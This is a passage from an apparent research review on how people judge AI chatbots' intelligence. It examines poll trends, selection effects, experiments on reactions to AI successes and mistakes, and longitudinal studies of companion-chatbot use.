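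Real data could be harder to interpret, because people who start using chatbots later may not be typical of the remaining non-users. If people who are more impressed by AI always start first, the 30% who join might rate it at 55, leaving the half of the population who still don't use chatbots at 47. Users would then average 57, and the gap would still be ten points although nobody had changed their mind. The table also includes a case in which use does raise ratings by ten points but bad news about AI lowers everyone's by three.

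| | Share using chatbots | Users' average | Non-users' average | Gap | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 60 | 50 | 10 | 52 |
| Use raises ratings | 50% | 60 | 50 | 10 | 55 |
| Only the first users were more impressed | 50% | 54 | 50 | 4 | 52 |
| More impressed people keep starting first | 50% | 57 | 47 | 10 | 52 |
| Use raises ratings, but bad news lowers everyone's | 50% | 57 | 47 | 10 | 52 |

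The last two rows have identical figures, though chatbot use has no effect in one and a large effect in the other. Polls that question different people each time could not distinguish the two cases, however many were run.

### What the national figures suggest

The national averages don't fit a large effect of chatbot use on ratings, assuming nothing else affected them. The average AIMS rating of AI's mental abilities rose by three points between 2021 and 2023. Pew found that 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so for their use alone to explain the rise, they would have had to raise their ratings by about 17 points on average. The average then fell back while the number of users kept growing. If use had raised each person's rating by ten points, the average in late 2024 should have been about two points above its 2021 level. Sampling error could hide a difference that small, so the AIMS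 data are better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

The share of people who told YouGov that AI already was or would probably become more intelligent than people fell by nine points between 2023 and 2026, while the share who had used ChatGPT more than doubled. This is the opposite of what we would expect if using chatbots made people think AI was more intelligent. Ratings of AI's current ability fit that idea slightly better. Between August 2025 and spring 2026, the share who called AI better than professionals rose by about two points on average. The share using AI at least weekly rose by nine points over a somewhat longer period, so if only new weekly users had changed their answers, at least a fifth of them would have had to do so. That is plausible, but sampling error or news of better models could also explain the rise.

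The same reasoning applies to approval, where the evidence for selection is better. Heavy users in the Annenberg survey were far more hopeful about AI than non-users. But Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' views of AI soured while their use of it increased. Either use does little to improve people's opinion of AI, or something else has worsened it by more.

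The change between Annenberg's two surveys may be an example of people sorting themselves into users and non-users according to their views of AI. In the spring, the share of heavy users who expected AI to be good for the country was 11 points below the share who expected harm. By the summer, the two shares were equal. Among non-users, the deficit grew from 35 points to 45. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 24 points to 45, although the national balance hardly changed. Over the same period, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of heavy users fell from 38% to 34%.

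If some people who disliked AI stopped using it, the remaining users would look more enthusiastic and the non-users more hostile. But some people may really have changed their minds in opposite directions, and the gap between users and non-users widened by only slightly more than sampling error could produce. Annenberg could test these explanations, because 1,241 people answered both surveys.

For perceived intelligence, even a simple comparison over time is missing. It would require asking the same question at two or more dates and reporting separate figures for users and non-users. YouGov has already asked twice how capable AI is now, so it could provide this comparison by breaking down both sets of answers by how often people use AI. If the gap between users and non-users had shrunk while the national figure stayed flat, selection would be the most likely explanation. If the gap had stayed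 the same, the question would remain open, and only following the same people over time or randomly assigning people to use AI could settle it.

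## Experiments on how people judge AI from its successes and mistakes

Several teams have shown people an AI system's successes and mistakes and then measured those people's expectations of it. In most of these experiments, the researchers randomly chose which answers each person saw, which rules out a selection effect.

### One ability for every task

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) proposes that people reason about AI the way a teacher reasons about a pupil, assuming that one who can solve a hard equation can also add fractions. In the paper's model, people think of a system as having a single level of ability within a field such as maths. They expect its chance of solving a task to rise with that ability and fall with the task's difficulty. Designers of standardised exams use models of this kind to estimate students' ability.

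The trouble comes from how people judge difficulty. They know what is hard for people and know much less about what is hard for AI, so they mix the two:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

The weight λ runs from 0, for someone who knows exactly what is hard for AI, to 1, for someone who assumes that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call this assumption human projection.

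Suppose someone thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak, so that the belief that it is strong starts at 0.5. A strong system solves 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. A weak system solves 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. The person then sees the system fail an easy task. Strong systems do this 5% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

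(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.14

The table shows the same calculation for all four things the person might see. The last column gives the chance, initially 45%, that the system will solve another hard task.

| What the person sees | How often a strong system does this | How often a weak system does this | Belief that the system is strong | Expected chance on another hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
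| Fails an easy task | 5% | 30% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Fails a hard task | 30% | 80% | 0.27 | 34% |
| Solves an easy task | 95% | 70% | 0.58 | 49% |
| Solves a hard task | 70% | 20% | 0.78 | 59% |

People's opinion of an AI's ability falls most when it fails an easy task and rises most when it solves a hard one. Solving an easy task barely changes their opinion, because even weak systems can usually do it.

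The example relies on weak systems failing easy tasks six times as often as strong ones, but hard tasks less than three times as often. (The formal version of this condition in *Human Learning about AI* has the inequality for failures the other way round. That must be a slip, since the prediction about easy failures would not follow from it.)

Judging ability by how hard a task is for people makes sense when judging a person, but it goes wrong with an AI if difficulty for people has no bearing on what the AI can do. Suppose a strong AI solves 85% of all tasks and a weak one 60%, whether people find them easy or hard. Someone who starts with a 0.5 probability that an AI is the strong one should lower it to 0.27 after any failure and raise it to 0.59 after any success. Someone who assumes that what is hard for people is hard for the AI will lower it too much when the AI fails an easy task and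 raise it too much when it solves a hard one.

### Predicting ChatGPT's maths results

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international maths test for schoolchildren, ranging from fourth grade to high school. Adults on Prolific attempted samples of the problems, and the share who got a problem wrong measured its difficulty for people. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 attempted each problem once and solved 82%, compared with 67% for people. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest, where people did better.

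In a December 2023 experiment, participants each tried ten problems and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT or a randomly chosen test-taker had answered each one correctly. Of these, 911 made predictions about ChatGPT and 222 about the test-taker, and neither group knew about the other. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus. The instructions never mentioned difficulty.

Participants expected both people and ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate did not fall as problems got harder for people. Participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

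The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. Participants judged its overall ability at school maths well but were poor at predicting where it would fail. A poll question about AI's overall ability would not have revealed this mistake.

The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people project only partly, or that they think machines are better at maths than people, since expectations of a very able person also fall less steeply. Among the tenth of participants most optimistic about the human test-takers, Dreyfuss and Raux found a slope of −0.35, close to the one for ChatGPT.

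They then tested how a single result changes expectations. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT would solve a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and estimated again. Seeing it solve a hard problem raised expectations more than seeing it solve an easy one, by about 13 points if we apply the regression estimate to the problems shown. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one, but only by about five points. This gap may be smaller because people also carry results over between similar tasks. Failing an easy problem suggests low ability, but an easy problem is not much like the hard one they were predicting. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that hard successes impress people than that easy mistakes put them off.

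### Handing work to an AI

People who project fully should end up using AI for everything or for nothing. Once they see it beat humans at hard tasks, they conclude that it is more able than humans and so must beat them at easy tasks too.

Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment in August 2024 with two sets of maths problems. People had solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. It was therefore best to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who would solve a final ten problems from each set.

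Some participants used an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and produced text that appeared as if someone were typing it. The others used a "black box" described in neutral language. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all the final problems, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group. By the end, the black-box group's estimates for easy and hard problems were unrelated, while the Morgan group's still tended to rise and fall together.

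The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the difference in over-adoption was about 20 people against nine. In an earlier run with 309 people, over-adoption of the black box was also lower, but the share who chose the best policy did not increase. Dreyfuss and Raux thought that participants had misjudged which set was harder, so for the later run they labelled the sets as grade-school and high-school level. The mistake also made only a small difference to the expected score, since giving everything to the AI would bring 13.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy. Most people in both groups chose the best policy, so full projection describes only a minority.

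Cheng and colleagues found that Americans described AI in increasingly human terms between 2023 and 2024. If a human-like image makes people project more, they may have come to expect AI to perform more like a person, making their expectations less accurate wherever AI's strengths differ from ours. This is a guess, because the experiment varied a name and a presentation style, not how participants themselves thought of AI.

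### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey picks each reply from a library of answers that people have checked, so when it goes wrong, it gives a good answer to a different question.

Some of these mix-ups are more understandable than others. If someone asks for the best brand of car seat, advice on where in the car to install it is useless, but a person might have misread the question that way. Advice on the best brand of baby food is just as useless, and hardly anyone would make that mistake. The researchers collected pairs of real mistakes like these, which other parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable.

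In one experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the same for everyone. The last two were useless, and parents were randomly assigned to see either reasonable or unreasonable mistakes. After each exchange, parents estimated how likely the chatbot was to answer a random parenting question correctly. Their estimates fell after both kinds of mistake, but 80% more after unreasonable ones.

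At the end, the parents could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) had used it. The choice of link reflects willingness to use the chatbot and not just its perceived ability, but parents who had seen unreasonable mistakes also gave lower estimates of its accuracy.

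Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents read too much into the strange mistakes. Dewey always gives the answer with the highest matching score, so a mistake that looks absurd does not necessarily mean Dewey is worse overall, and most of its answers are very useful. The strange mistakes may also do less harm, because no parent would confuse advice about baby food with advice about car seats. But parents who knew nothing about the matching system had little choice except to judge Dewey as they would a person, and the researchers do not claim that projection is irrational. A rough rule that is quick to learn can be better than an accurate one that takes hundreds of examples.

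### A test that did not find the effect

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but mostly found that they did not. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for a correct diagram.

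More mistakes led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. The type of mistake mattered much less. The average bid was 23 cents after easy mistakes and 25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the experiment. Easy mistakes lowered these ratings more than hard ones did, which is some sign of projection. An exploratory analysis also suggested that easy mistakes lowered the bids of people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI.

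The bids may have shown so little because Anthis and colleagues first gave participants a summary that included the percentage of failures. Someone who knows that a tool fails three times in ten has less need to judge its ability from the kind of mistake it makes. Dreyfuss and Raux didn't give participants a failure rate, and ordinary chatbot users don't get one either.

The bids also changed less than the tool's success rate did. With a 50-cent reward, a tool that works nine times in ten is worth about 45 cents to a risk-neutral person, and one that works half the time is worth 25 cents. The bids fell by only six cents between those two cases. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and doubts about their own skill may have kept all the bids low.

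### How opinions spread between subjects

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people generalise from one answer to other topics. A person may, for example, expect an LLM that answers one maths question correctly to answer others, without taking this as evidence that it knows law. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 pairs of estimates, using questions from 79 sets covering school subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles.

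When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers then trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a person would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

Some of the examples look a lot like projection. BERT predicts that people who see an LLM answer a basic question about colour correctly are unlikely to change their minds about whether it can answer a complex chemistry question, but are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong. Similarly, in the worked example above, success on an easy question raises the belief only from 0.50 to 0.58, while failure lowers it to 0.14. Vafa and colleagues caution that such readings of individual examples don't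 hold everywhere.

Dreyfuss and Raux explain the many unchanged estimates by saying that people see ability in maths as related to ability in physics, but much less to ability in literature. On this account, people credit AI with several abilities, some of which are related, as they are in humans, rather than with a single intelligence that covers everything.

Seeing an AI succeed can make people too confident in it. In one example from Vafa and colleagues, people who saw an LLM work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question. Llama-2, a model from Meta, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. The researchers then used BERT, a language model, to predict people's expectations, and compared these predictions with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched the predicted expectations best for users willing to rely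 on a model that is more likely right than wrong. It matched them worst for users who want to be 99% sure, because the expectations were too high. But at that level the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expectations were BERT's predictions rather than people's own answers, so this is weak evidence that better models mislead cautious users more.

People's opinions of an AI assistant seem to carry over more from one task to another when they spend longer with it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and the order of the tasks varied. People who rated the assistant's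 accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher, although the tasks had little in common. The lower figure adjusts for some people giving generous ratings throughout.

Participants also learned slowly. Biswas and colleagues asked them in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate, then used the replies to calculate how much each result should have changed it under Bayes' rule. The actual changes were about half as large. At that rate, the failure on an easy task in the worked example would lower the belief from 0.50 to about 0.32 instead of 0.14. People who start with a wrong idea of what a chatbot can do may therefore need many answers to correct it.

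### Ratings before and after a session

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) measured how intelligent people thought a chatbot was before and after working with it. Each of the 162 American participants used one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest. An introductory page described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse than it was. Participants then used it to recreate a picture, write a message about a sales job and invent funny acronyms, spending at least five minutes on each.

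On a scale from 1 to 7, the first intelligence ratings averaged 5.46 for oversold models, 5.33 for accurately described ones and 4.79 for undersold ones. Over the session, ratings of undersold models rose and ratings of oversold models fell, with larger changes when the description was more misleading. Ratings of accurately described models fell slightly. The gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, so the few sentences people read at the start still affected their opinions after three tasks. The descriptions influenced frequent chatbot users as much as everyone else.

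The paper presents the first ratings as a response to the introductory page, but its description of the procedure puts those ratings before the page. If participants gave the ratings first, the page cannot have caused the gap between the oversold and undersold groups. The gap's later narrowing could then be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to the average when measured again. But chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand experiments, so the order in the procedure is probably a writing error.

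The experiment suggests that using a chatbot can raise or lower people's view of its intelligence, depending on what they expected. Feeling that the model had met their expectations and becoming more confident in working with it both predicted how participants' ratings changed, but the quality of the work they produced did not. This is not very surprising, because participants reported their ratings, confidence and met expectations in the same session, and anyone who enjoyed it would tend to score high on each. GPT-5 judged the quality of the work, which for funny acronyms is largely a matter of taste. The experiment also combines media exposure with personal use, because its introductory page is a message about AI, much like the articles and videos that other researchers have tested.

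Chatting with an AI can also leave people's view of its ability unchanged. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told participants that an AI system had predicted which of two options they would pick in a game for money. In one experiment, participants who first exchanged a few messages with GPT-4.1 estimated the system's accuracy at 62.9% on average, compared with 62.1% for those who had not chatted. The messages gave no evidence of whether the system could predict their choices, so participants had little reason to change their minds. In another experiment, participants saw over five rounds whether the predictions came true, and their estimate of the system's accuracy stayed at about 58%. That was also reasonable, because its actual accuracy rose from 51% to 59%.

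One short conversation may improve people's view of a particular chatbot without changing their view of AI in general. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who talked to an AI about their feelings for five minutes found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. People who talked to a human stranger also found their partner less judgmental than expected, so that effect was not specific to AI. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* reports no change in general attitudes to AI after one counselling chat, whether participants believed they were talking to an AI or a human. These experiments did not measure perceived intelligence.

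School studies have combined using chatbots with lessons about them. In *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023), Theophilou, Koyutürk and colleagues gave 21 Italian high school students a two-hour workshop with ChatGPT. The students' sense that AI threatens people's jobs and safety fell from 4.17 to 3.73 on a seven-point scale. According to *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), middle and high school pupils in a chatbot design study became much more aware that chatbots make things up, while their tendency to see AI as human-like did not change significantly. Both studies only compared pupils' answers before and after, so they cannot separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of being taught about its faults.

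### Why one chatbot can impress and disappoint

If people judge AI by human standards of difficulty, what they ask it will affect how intelligent they think it is. Suppose two people start with the beliefs in the worked example and use the same chatbot, which gets nine out of every 11 questions right, easy or hard (82%, ChatGPT's score on the maths problems). One of them asks 11 easy questions. The two wrong answers lower this person's confidence that the chatbot is strong by more than the nine right answers raise it, so it falls from 50% to 30%. The other asks 11 hard questions, sees the same number of right and wrong answers, and ends up more than 99% sure that the chatbot is strong.

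Real people revise their beliefs more slowly and ask a mixture of questions, so the contrast should be milder in practice. It could still matter for polls. If programmers became more impressed by AI while people who mostly ask it simple factual questions became less impressed, the changes could cancel out in the national average.

Most of these experiments also made it clear which answers were wrong, whereas chatbot users have to notice mistakes themselves. They can usually spot a mistake in something easy, such as the date of a public holiday, but a wrong answer to a hard question may look right and raise their opinion of the chatbot when it should lower it. People who use chatbots for work they cannot check would then tend to overrate them. None of the sessions lasted long enough to show whether such effects build up, which would take studies that follow people through weeks of use.

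### Whether the findings apply to newer models

Most of the AI systems in these experiments are out of date. The maths results come from the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, and Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama-2 and models of similar age. AFP reported that AI systems from two Chinese companies have since scored 100% on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A current system would probably solve nearly all of the 414 school problems. Dreyfuss and Raux say they did not intend ChatGPT's results to describe the best models.

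A better model would change the effects of projection more than projection itself. If an AI solved all 414 problems, its results would still be unrelated to how hard the problems are for humans. People who expected it to do worse on the hard problems would underrate it there, but they could no longer overrate it on the easy ones. Projection would then make people underrate AI. The public's ratings of AI at medical diagnosis err in the same direction.

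There is good reason to think that people still project, but less than they did. In the model, people fall back on human difficulty because they have only a vague idea of which tasks are hard for AI. Experience should make that idea clearer and λ smaller. The result from Anthis and colleagues would fit this, since easy mistakes seemed to lower bids more only among people who rarely follow AI. Others may have heard that chatbots can fail at simple tasks, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", and stopped taking such failures as a sign of general stupidity. Vafa and colleagues also expected that people's generalisations might change as they came to know LLMs better.

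However, a third of the people who worked with Morgan were still giving it every task after 60 rounds of feedback. What people learn about one model also may not hold for the next, so someone who learned in 2024 what chatbots get wrong could be relying on outdated information by 2026. On balance, projection has probably weakened among regular users but not disappeared.

The most direct check would be to repeat the prediction experiment with a current model and see whether the slope is still near −0.32. A flatter slope would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that people had stopped projecting, or only that they now expected AI to solve almost any school maths problem.

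## Studies that follow the same people over time

People's opinion of a chatbot may change in the month after their first session. Some researchers have questioned the same people repeatedly over weeks or months, an approach that Cheng and colleagues also recommended in their study of metaphors for AI.

### Why the first rating has to come before use

Suppose someone rates AI's intelligence at 40 out of 100 before trying ChatGPT, 65 after the first week and 55 six months later. The rating rose by 15 points overall, but a study that recruited this person in the second week would record a fall of ten points, which could suggest that experience makes people think less of AI. The same study would record no change for someone who went from 40 to 60 in the first week and stayed there, as if using ChatGPT had not affected their opinion.

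Researchers also have to match each person's answers across surveys. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a research organisation that gave 550 employees licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, in May 2024. It compares two surveys of these employees, but only across the whole sample, which limits what can be said about individuals.

Even a well-matched study has two weaknesses. Participants who lose interest drop out, so those who remain are keener than the original group. Being asked every week whether a chatbot is conscious may also change how people think about the question, whatever the chatbot does. A comparison group that answers the same questions without using a chatbot helps with the second problem.

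### Three weeks of Replika or word games

For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to one of two daily tasks for 21 days. One group chatted for at least ten minutes a day with Replika, the companion app whose regular users the same researchers had surveyed in 2023. The control group played word games such as Wordle for the same time. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof. The 155 people who finished, 78 of them in the Replika group, did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

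On days 7, 14 and 21, participants answered 22 questions about how human-like the chatbot or game was. The questions covered whether it could feel pain or love, was conscious, could plan and remember, and seemed more like a machine or a person. Planning and remembering are the closest of these to intelligence, but Guingrich and Graziano averaged them with the rest into a single anthropomorphism score.

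They did not publish the average score for each day, so their paper does not show whether Replika came to seem more or less human between the first week and the third. They did publish how closely the scores were linked to how much participants said, on day 1, that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. People who wanted this more tended to see Replika as more human-like. The correlation was 0.34 on day 7, 0.45 on day 14 and 0.38 on day 21, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. With 78 people, the differences between those three figures could easily be chance, so the link looks moderate and steady.

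Among the word-game players, the same correlation was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Loneliness on day 1 also did not predict how human Replika seemed. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that a loneliness score does not measure whether a person is motivated to seek contact with others.

Participants answered the question about company before they knew which task they would get, so talking to Replika cannot have caused their answers. The wish for company could create a selection effect if people who want company are more likely to download companion apps. In an exploratory analysis, people who already credited AI in general with more ability to plan and act also saw Replika as more human-like, which is further evidence that people's earlier opinions of AI carry over to the chatbots they use.

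The study still has no baseline rating of the chatbot, because participants had not used Replika on day 1 and could not judge it. It therefore cannot show any jump in the first week. The control group rated word games instead (some players credited the games with mental qualities), so there are no ratings of Replika from people who had not used it. Guingrich and Graziano could have shown both groups a description of the app on day 1 and asked for a rating, as they did with non-users in 2023.

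The researchers measured general attitudes to AI in all four surveys, including the one on day 1. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether three weeks with a chatbot changes how people feel about AI in general. The paper does not include that comparison, and the questions are more about hopes and worries than about AI's intelligence.

### A new chatbot compared with a familiar one

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked directly about perceived intelligence more than once. They first surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.ai, another companion service, about their own AI companions. They then invited some of these users to talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had no persona and gave answers of under 150 words. After each session, participants rated the chatbot on the same 22 measures they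 had used for their own companions.

The table shows two of those measures, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap is the researchers' estimate of how much lower the new chatbot scored than the person's own companion.

| Week | People taking part | Intelligence | Gap from own companion | Human-likeness | Gap from own companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 5.55 | 0.01 | 4.34 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 95 | 4.75 | 0.81 | 3.82 | 0.67 |
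| 3 | 91 | 5.07 | 0.48 | 4.08 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 84 | 5.30 | 0.24 | 4.16 | 0.27 |

After the first session, people rated the new chatbot almost exactly as intelligent as the companion they already had. A week later they rated it 0.8 points lower. The gap widened significantly in week 2 on 16 of the 22 measures and then narrowed. By week 4, the remaining gap in intelligence ratings could have been due to chance.

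Ratings of the chatbot's capacity to feel started 0.8 points below those of people's own companions and were 0.9 points below in week 4. Participants evidently came to see the new chatbot as nearly as clever as their companion but less able to feel.

Hwang and colleagues fitted curves to the ratings and projected that, on most measures, the new chatbot would match people's own companions after two to four more sessions. This forecast deserves little weight because they used U-shaped curves, which keep rising once they turn upwards. A curve that dips in the second week and then starts to recover will therefore always predict a full recovery.

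All the participants already used AI companions, so the study has no ratings from before they first used a chatbot. It also had no comparison group giving ratings over the same weeks. The participants rated their own companions only once, at the start, and their opinions of those companions could also have changed during the month.

### Novelty and disappointment

People often respond strongly to a new technology because it is new, and the response fades as they get used to it. Researchers call this a novelty effect. *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?* (2024) reports a study in which 8- and 9-year-olds answered questions about a social robot six times. Their tendency to see it as human-like peaked after the first meeting. Guingrich and Graziano describe a similar result from Croes and Antheunis (2021), in which 118 adults talked to a chatbot called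 Mitsuku seven times over three weeks and found it less socially attractive over time.

Disappointment fits the ratings in the study by Hwang and colleagues better than novelty does, since novelty would explain why they fell in week 2 but not why they rose again. Participants' ratings of their own companions strongly predicted their ratings of the new chatbot, so they may have begun by assuming that it was just as good. When it proved plainer, they marked it down, and once they expected less of it, they judged it more kindly. Morabito and colleagues found something similar within a single session, in which people who had read an exaggerated description of a chatbot lowered their ratings as they used it.

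The chatbot also changed. From the second session on, it could draw on a participant's earlier conversations, so by weeks 3 and 4 it had more information about them and may have given better answers. Someone who rated it more intelligent in week 4 than in week 2 could have been responding to a real improvement.

Dropout is another possible explanation for the rise, because people who were less engaged with the chatbot were more likely to leave. The number of participants fell by 11 between weeks 2 and 4. If those 11 had rated the chatbot's intelligence at 3 on average in week 2, the other 84 must have averaged 4.98 that week, compared with 4.75 for the whole group. Their leaving would then explain about two-fifths of the later rise. To explain all of it, their average rating would have had to be below the bottom of the scale.

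Hwang and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. They could have told a random half of participants beforehand that the chatbot was basic, which should have reduced any disappointment, and then switched off its memory for a random half of each group.

Whatever the cause, the results depend heavily on when people are asked. The fall of 0.8 points between the first and second weeks is larger than the gap that Morabito and colleagues found, on the same seven-point scale, between people who had read flattering and unflattering descriptions of a chatbot. A study that measured opinion once, a week after people started, could reach a different conclusion from one that waited a month.

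Fading novelty among users can explain little of the national decline in ratings since spring 2023, because few adults had used ChatGPT by then.

Most people in the Replika group also lost interest once the study was over. Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it. In the word-game group, 40 of 65 had kept playing.

### Trials that asked only at the end

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot, how empathetic it seemed and whether they saw it as a friend. They asked only at the end, so the answers cannot show whether a month of conversation changed anyone's view.

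Random assignment can make up for the lack of a first rating, but only for testing something that differs between the groups. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text or one of two voices, and people perceived the more expressive voice as more empathetic than the neutral one. That comparison shows an effect of the voice, but the trial could not show an effect of using ChatGPT because every group used it. Nearly half of the participants had already been using ChatGPT at least a few times a week.

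The same difficulty affects the month-long trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which studied AI that seeks a relationship with its user. Participants said beforehand what their ideal AI assistant would be like, for example more of a tool or more of a friend. But they gave their beliefs about AI consciousness only at the end of the trial or, if they had talked to the AI just once, a month later.

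### Panels that could answer the question

There seems to be no published national panel study of how the same people's ratings of AI's intelligence changed after they started using chatbots. The closest is an American panel that the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research institute, surveyed through Prolific every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues describe the six surveys in *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*.

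The third questionnaire, Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends_Wave3*, contains both necessary measures. Users reported how often they had used AI over the past two months, from never to several times a day. They also rated their favourite AI system on five scales, including unintelligent to intelligent, incompetent to competent, foolish to sensible and irresponsible to responsible. Because of the responsibility scale, the combined score reflects some moral approval as well as perceived intelligence.

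Changes in these ratings will need careful interpretation. Users rated their favourite system, while people who had not started using AI yet rated AI systems in general, so anyone who took up a chatbot between two surveys answered a different question the second time. A user whose favourite changed from Siri to ChatGPT might give a higher rating without having changed their mind about either. The questionnaire also ended early for people who did not use AI and were not open to using it. Someone who tried a chatbot, thought it stupid and gave up on AI for good would not be asked for a rating, so the data would miss their lower opinion.

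Luther and Sarigül, in *From Tools to Companions?*, report early results from 1,007 participants in this panel. Over time, participants increasingly chose "tool" over "social actor", meaning some kind of social being, to describe AI. The researchers had expected the opposite shift, and expected it to make people think AI more intelligent. Participants who saw AI as a social actor rated it as more intelligent than those who saw it as a tool, but this link did not strengthen over time. Intentions to use AI started high and declined, with a small recovery.

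This seems to conflict with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants increasingly compared AI to friends and teachers. But that study ended in August 2024, the month before the panel began, and it asked for any metaphor, while the panel offered two choices. Both results could also hold for the same months, since individuals may see a chatbot as more of a tool the longer they use it, while each new sample includes people who have used chatbots that are more sociable. Luther and Sarigül's summary gives no trend for the intelligence ratings, but the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien plans to study perceived intelligence over time.

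Several larger panels have part of what is needed:

- Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,123 members of its standing American panel about ChatGPT early that year. Pew had asked American adults in August 2024 how AI compares with people at eight jobs. Repeating that question to the same people would allow a comparison between those who had since taken up ChatGPT and those who had not.
- GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* reports that in 2023 almost half of the members of a German panel had tried ChatGPT and one in five had not heard of it. The panel therefore holds attitudes to AI from people who had yet to use it, including whether they thought it helps with work.
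- *The next media fueled moral technology panic*, from the University of Amsterdam, draws on a panel that began shortly after ChatGPT's launch. Its questions covered awareness of ChatGPT, its expected effect on society and feelings about it, but not its intelligence.

A study described as "longitudinal" is not necessarily a panel study. The University of South Carolina uses the word in *The future is here. Are we ready?* for its tracker of American opinion, which consists of four surveys of about 1,050 people each. The university emphasises that it used the same method every time but does not mention questioning the same people again, so the tracker could be a repeated cross-section, which uses a new sample for each survey.

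A panel of 1,000 people could be large enough to detect a shift in new ChatGPT users' opinions the size of the dip in week 2, though not a slight one. The share of Americans who have used ChatGPT rose by about ten points between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys, so a panel that size might include 100 people who started within a year. If their changes of opinion varied as much as the first-week ratings that Hwang and colleagues collected, the margin of error on the average change would be about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

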